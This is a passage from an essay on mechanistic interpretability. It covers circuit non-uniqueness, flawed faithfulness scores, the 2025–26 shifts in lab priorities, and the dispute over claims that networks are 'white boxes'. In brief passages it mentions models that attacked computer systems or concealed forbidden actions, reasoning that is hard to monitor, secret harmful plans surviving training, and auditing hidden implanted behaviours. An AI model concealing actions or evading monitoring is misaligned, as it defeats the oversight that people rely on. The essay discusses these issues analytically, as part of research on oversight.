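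Both papers recovered the intended mechanisms in toy networks where the researchers knew what to look for. SPD handled somewhat larger and more complex examples than APD, but these were still far from a useful language model. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treated finding a readable way to divide a dense model's parameters as an unsolved problem. It presented sparse models as a place to develop methods for explaining weights in the meantime.

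### Several circuits for the same network

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour might not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to search exhaustively, including ones trained on simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm didn't single out one explanation either, because several algorithms could match the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

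Redundancy is one way a network can have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same behavior. Suppose a network contains two separate copies of the XOR circuit, adds their outputs and answers yes if the total is above 0.5. Either copy alone always gives the right answer, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one, omitting half of the network's computation.

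The original XOR circuit also shows that the same parts can have two interpretations. h₁ could be a count of how many inputs are 1, with the output subtracting 2 when both are. Alternatively, h₁ could be the sum of "at least one is 1" and "both are 1". Subtracting "both" twice then leaves "at least one, but not both". When the inputs are 0 or 1, both accounts give the right value for every unit, so no experiment on those inputs can distinguish them.

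This non-uniqueness differs from the reordering and rescaling of weights because here the weights are fixed and fully known, while the explanation varies.

One reply is to require that a circuit be necessary as well as sufficient, which removes some of the ambiguity. Deleting one copy of the duplicated XOR circuit wouldn't change the answer, which would show that another part of the network can also compute it. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on their circuits. The test doesn't help choose between the two interpretations of h₁, but these differ so little that a reader could use either to predict what the network will do.

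Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across explanations. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. Méloux and colleagues themselves considered that a unique explanation might be unnecessary, as long as an explanation predicts a model's behaviour and allows people to change it. That standard is reasonable for many practical purposes, but less reassuring for ruling out a hidden mechanism, because one sufficient explanation doesn't exclude another.

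### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers choose between circuits by scoring them. They usually replace everything outside a circuit and measure how closely its output probabilities match the full model's. They call this score faithfulness, although a circuit can match the outputs without describing how the model computes them. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported that the circuit with the better score can also be worse at reproducing the model's answers.

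Researchers compared pairs of same-size circuits to check whether the one with the better faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The circuits came from four automated methods, including ACDC and EAP, applied to four language-model tasks. When the replacement signals came from donor prompts, the circuit with the better score agreed with the full model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

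The problem also arose without any discovery method. The researchers randomly swapped parts of published circuits and compared the altered versions, and the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs. In a task where the model has to complete a year so that it falls after a given one, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the replacements were zeros instead of donor signals. In those misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the full model less often than the other circuit, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

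Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to the altered conditions in which a circuit runs. As in the patched XOR network, the remaining parts receive combinations of signals that might never occur normally. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement signals. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly and restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. Because they chose pairs with this error, the result supports their explanation but doesn't show how often restoring signals would help in general.

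The score still has some value, since with donor signals it was wrong in only a minority of pairs. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge an ordinary reason why the two measures can disagree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% is very close to the full model but has the wrong answer, while one that gives 90% and 10% has the right answer but is much further away. The check on new prompts also used donor signals, so it didn't show the undisturbed mechanism directly.

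Causal scrubbing may offer a better test. Gao and colleagues, who relied on average activations, wrote that full confidence in their circuits would need some form of it. The method replaces an activation only with others that should be interchangeable with it if the proposed explanation is right. Unlike a faithfulness score, which tests only which parts the researcher kept, it tests the researcher's claims about what those parts do.

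### From a part that matters to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the field has good tools but no general logic for inferring mechanisms from the results those tools produce. They describe several places where researchers can conclude more than the evidence supports.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe might read a sentence's grammatical structure from a network's activations even though the network's task doesn't require it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove or change it and check whether later computations change as expected.

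A part of a network may affect a behaviour without performing the job a researcher assigns to it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The region isn't essential for song; silencing it suddenly disturbed other regions that depended on it. A researcher who patches an attention head could similarly mistake a disturbance elsewhere in the network for evidence of what the head does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed job in advance and predicting which later quantities should change, which should not, and where in the network the effect should appear.

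Even correct descriptions of the parts don't determine how they are organised. In mice preparing a movement, both halves of one brain area hold a signal about what the mouse will do. The signal quickly recovered after researchers briefly silenced one half, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both, so each half could restore the other. Silencing one half alone would not have revealed this. Researchers should test the backup heads in the name circuit the same way, by removing heads in combination.

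These distinctions also help in judging the results above. If patching a head changes an answer, that head matters. For the circuits that handle names and quotation marks, researchers also described what the parts do, how they depend on one another, and what should happen when someone interferes with them. The prediction about long lists is particularly strong evidence because it concerned unfamiliar inputs and the researchers tested it on the complete model. None of these studies explains how the thousands of other mechanisms in the same model work or interact.

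### Priorities in late 2026

By the end of 2026, two of the leading industry teams had moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress and contribute directly to making advanced AI safe.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

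Lindsey's reasons for the change include new demands on the team and concerns about other methods of oversight. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. These are reasons to want answers soon, and they don't establish that a full account is impossible, but the change suggests that the team doesn't expect one in time to meet those needs.

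Single neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model without knowing how the rest of it works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training.

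Others still hope for more complete explanations. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuit patterns recur in dense models. They also suggest training a sparse model with bridges to explain a large model's behaviour on one important subject, such as deception. They expect that automated tools may be needed to make sense of the very large circuits behind complex behaviour. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. A correct description of every part could then be too long for anyone to understand.

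In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and propose a counterpart to physics, a theory that would predict overall quantities such as a network's error from its data, design and training. The theory would deliberately leave out most of the detail. It could explain why training produces networks with certain general properties, but a researcher would still have to look for the circuit to learn why a particular model answered "Austin".

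## Claims that deep networks are already transparent

Researchers have explained only a small part of what any large network does, yet some people have argued that deep networks are already transparent. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing access to a network's weights with understanding what the weights do. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that AI developers had solved the black-box problem. Later that year the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called networks "white boxes", but their claim was about what people can do with access to the weights.

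### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In a letter to President Biden defending open-source AI, Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often call models black boxes, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It repeated the claim in written evidence to the inquiry that led to the House of Lords (2024) report on large language models. In December 2023 Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told a US Senate forum that the industry's recent advances had "now solved this problem", but he didn't name any of them (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

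The claim supported an argument about security, in which Casado compared open-source software to peer review because thousands or even millions of people can search each line for flaws. Such review works for ordinary programs because a programmer wrote each line for a reason. But the code that runs a neural network is short, and the network's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned weights that nobody wrote. Publishing the weights lets outsiders test a model and experiment on it, but they can't check a weight for mistakes as they would a line of code. The comparison therefore works for networks only if people can tell what the weights do.

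Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects several of their responses on a page titled *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. In 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI, later the first author of the study of sparse transformers, called it accurate to say that we don't understand how neural networks work.

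The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Carmack later said that he hadn't proofread it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They are committed opponents of the firm's position on AI, but the two admissions leave little doubt that the claim was false.

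Publicity from AI companies may have contributed to the mistake. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, blamed the way Anthropic promoted its research on sparse autoencoders, which he thought had not yet proved more useful than existing methods in practice. Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained, and that the investment firm was responsible for the error. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that broad statements about interpretable features encouraged the misconception. When Casado wrote to the Senate, Anthropic had published its autoencoder results for a small one-layer transformer. The results for a large model came five months later and didn't solve the problem either.

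### What access to the weights allows

Belrose and Pope made their more careful claim in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), an essay arguing that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. They said that developers can observe and change everything inside a network, and can calculate which changes to the weights will produce the behaviour they want, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments.

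The calculation uses gradients. Without them, a developer could change one weight or bias slightly, rerun the network to see whether the error fell, and repeat this for each of the others. For the earlier network with 30,901 weights and biases, a single round would take that many extra runs. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Training works without anyone having to understand the network. Suppose the XOR network's output weight on h₂ is wrongly set to −1 instead of −2. When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for the weight on h₁ and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for the weight on h₂. Training subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and −1.2, and the output becomes 0.6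 × 2 − 1.2 = 0.

However, this step also lowers the output for inputs with a single 1 from 1 to 0.6. Someone who knew that h₂ detects when both inputs are 1 would have changed only its weight, which leaves the other outputs unchanged. Training can find the same solution only if its examples include those other cases. Gradients therefore give developers good control over behaviour they can measure on their examples, but less assurance about other behaviour.

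Access also makes possible exact experiments that neuroscientists can't run on a person. Belrose and Pope pointed out that researchers can reset a model after each trial, so earlier trials don't affect later ones, and can repeat a trial with one change.

Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, used this kind of access in 2024 to correct a mistake in Meta's language model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. They had already recorded which text most activated each of the model's neurons and used another model to summarise the results in English. Some of the neurons that responded most strongly to the question were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

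Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same correction would have been trivial in a five-line program. The experiment shows that these neurons contributed to the error, but not how the model compares numbers in general or what else those neurons do.

### The dispute over "white boxes"

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what happens inside it. Access to the weights gave him some hope, but he thought interpretability research was too slow. He also expected that understanding networks better would help people make them more capable before it helped make them safe.

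Pope replied under Soares's post that this misread the essay. He and Belrose had used "white box" to mean that optimisation works better when it can use a system's internals, which is true even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. This claim is much easier to defend, but it isn't about transparency in the usual sense, and it is compatible with every premise of the feature-mixing argument. Belrose later co-wrote the study in which two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations found largely different features.

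Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that people stop using "black box" and "white box" altogether, because different fields define them differently. He proposed two statements that both sides should accept:

- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". The designers of an aeroplane or an ordinary computer program could usually explain its behaviour far sooner, often in minutes for a program.
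- Anyone training a language model can inspect all its weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Nobody can do this even with a mouse's brain.

Byrnes's estimate of "decades" now looks too pessimistic for some prompts. Researchers using attribution graphs could partly explain an answer such as "Austin" within hours. But the method worked for only a minority of prompts, so the contrast with ordinary software remains.

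He also questioned how far the advantages of access would extend. Experiments are repeatable only if the model stays the same between trials. A language model's weights don't change while it answers a question, but a future system might keep learning as it runs, as a brain does. Results from an earlier version might then be unreliable for the current one.

Belrose and Pope argued that training would remove any secret plan to harm people, because gradient descent could put the parts of the network that support the plan to better use. Byrnes answered that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, and suggested that this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent. If he is right, the example is not strong evidence against Belrose and Pope's prediction for language models. But access to the weights doesn't confirm the prediction either. To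 check it in a particular network, researchers would need a way to recognise such a plan in the network's behaviour or internals.

### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple computers and Atari game consoles. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

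They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from running. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip had a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, and a game may depend on one because its program happens to need that operation.

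Other methods gave similarly incomplete results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical search for patterns shared by many transistors found real signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses revealed how the chip organises its information processing.

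The experiment is strong evidence that complete data and exact interventions don't produce understanding by themselves. It doesn't show that such a system can't be understood, since engineers understand the chip well. Jonas and Kording observed the chip running only three programs, all of them complicated. They might have learned much more from short test programs that each used a single instruction. Researchers use similarly controlled inputs in activation patching, where they write pairs of nearly identical prompts. But the chip may be an easier case than a trained network, because people designed it as separate modules with definite purposes.

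### Knowing what each number is for

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They argue that its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play. Interpretability researchers can often do no more than associate a number with a concept. Yudkowsky and Soares put these researchers' understanding at less than a thousandth of that of Deep Blue's engineers, but admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

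Deep Blue was decomposable in Lipton's sense, because its engineers understood the rules by which it searched and scored positions, and could use them to investigate a surprising move. It was not simulatable, because it examined more than 100 million chess positions a second, too many for a person to work through during a game. A list of a deep network's weights is an equally complete record of the calculation, but it doesn't explain what each part is for.

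### Explaining the training instead of the weights

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that people trying to understand neural networks may be studying the wrong thing. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They therefore proposed that the architecture and training procedure are much easier to understand than the trained network. They suggested that the same might be true of brains, whose rules for development and learning could be simpler than the connections those rules produce.

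The proposal instead attributes the difficulty of reading networks to how much they store. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to store a great deal about what they look like. Even if each weight had a clear meaning, a full account would be very long, as it is for the additive model with 4,456 terms. On this view, separating mixed features would make the parts of a network readable, but a description of the whole would still be too long to grasp.

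The code and training data can explain some of a network's general tendencies, such as the image classifier's association of dumbbells with arms. But running the same code with different starting random numbers can produce networks with different weights and somewhat different behaviour, and the code alone can't explain why one of them makes a mistake that another avoids. Being able to read the code is also not enough for algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, which requires understanding what the training procedure will do.

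### The argument in 2025

Some critics of the AI industry have also called the black box a myth, but for different reasons from Andreessen Horowitz. In Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, Eryk Salvaggio argues that people often treat a language model's behaviour as mysterious when it has an ordinary explanation. If a prompt evokes integrity, or wrongdoing, the model generates similar text. This may well explain why a model behaved ethically in one test and unethically in another. However, the explanation relies on the prompt and the training data, and Salvaggio accepts that the inner workings of the network's connected neurons are a real black box.

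Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are right to be concerned that developers don't understand how their own systems work. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports that developers almost never know the mechanisms their networks have learned.

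Academic researchers gave the US government the opposite advice from Andreessen Horowitz's. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* described current AI systems as black boxes and argued that this was preventing people from building many ambitious applications. Interpretability researchers have an interest in describing the problem as unsolved, since they want support for their work, but many have also become less optimistic about what that work can achieve. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the hope of fully understanding a model hadn't really worked out, and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough for the robust guarantees some people want. He had come to favor probes, which he called simple and boring but effective, and wanted to use them alongside other imperfect checks.
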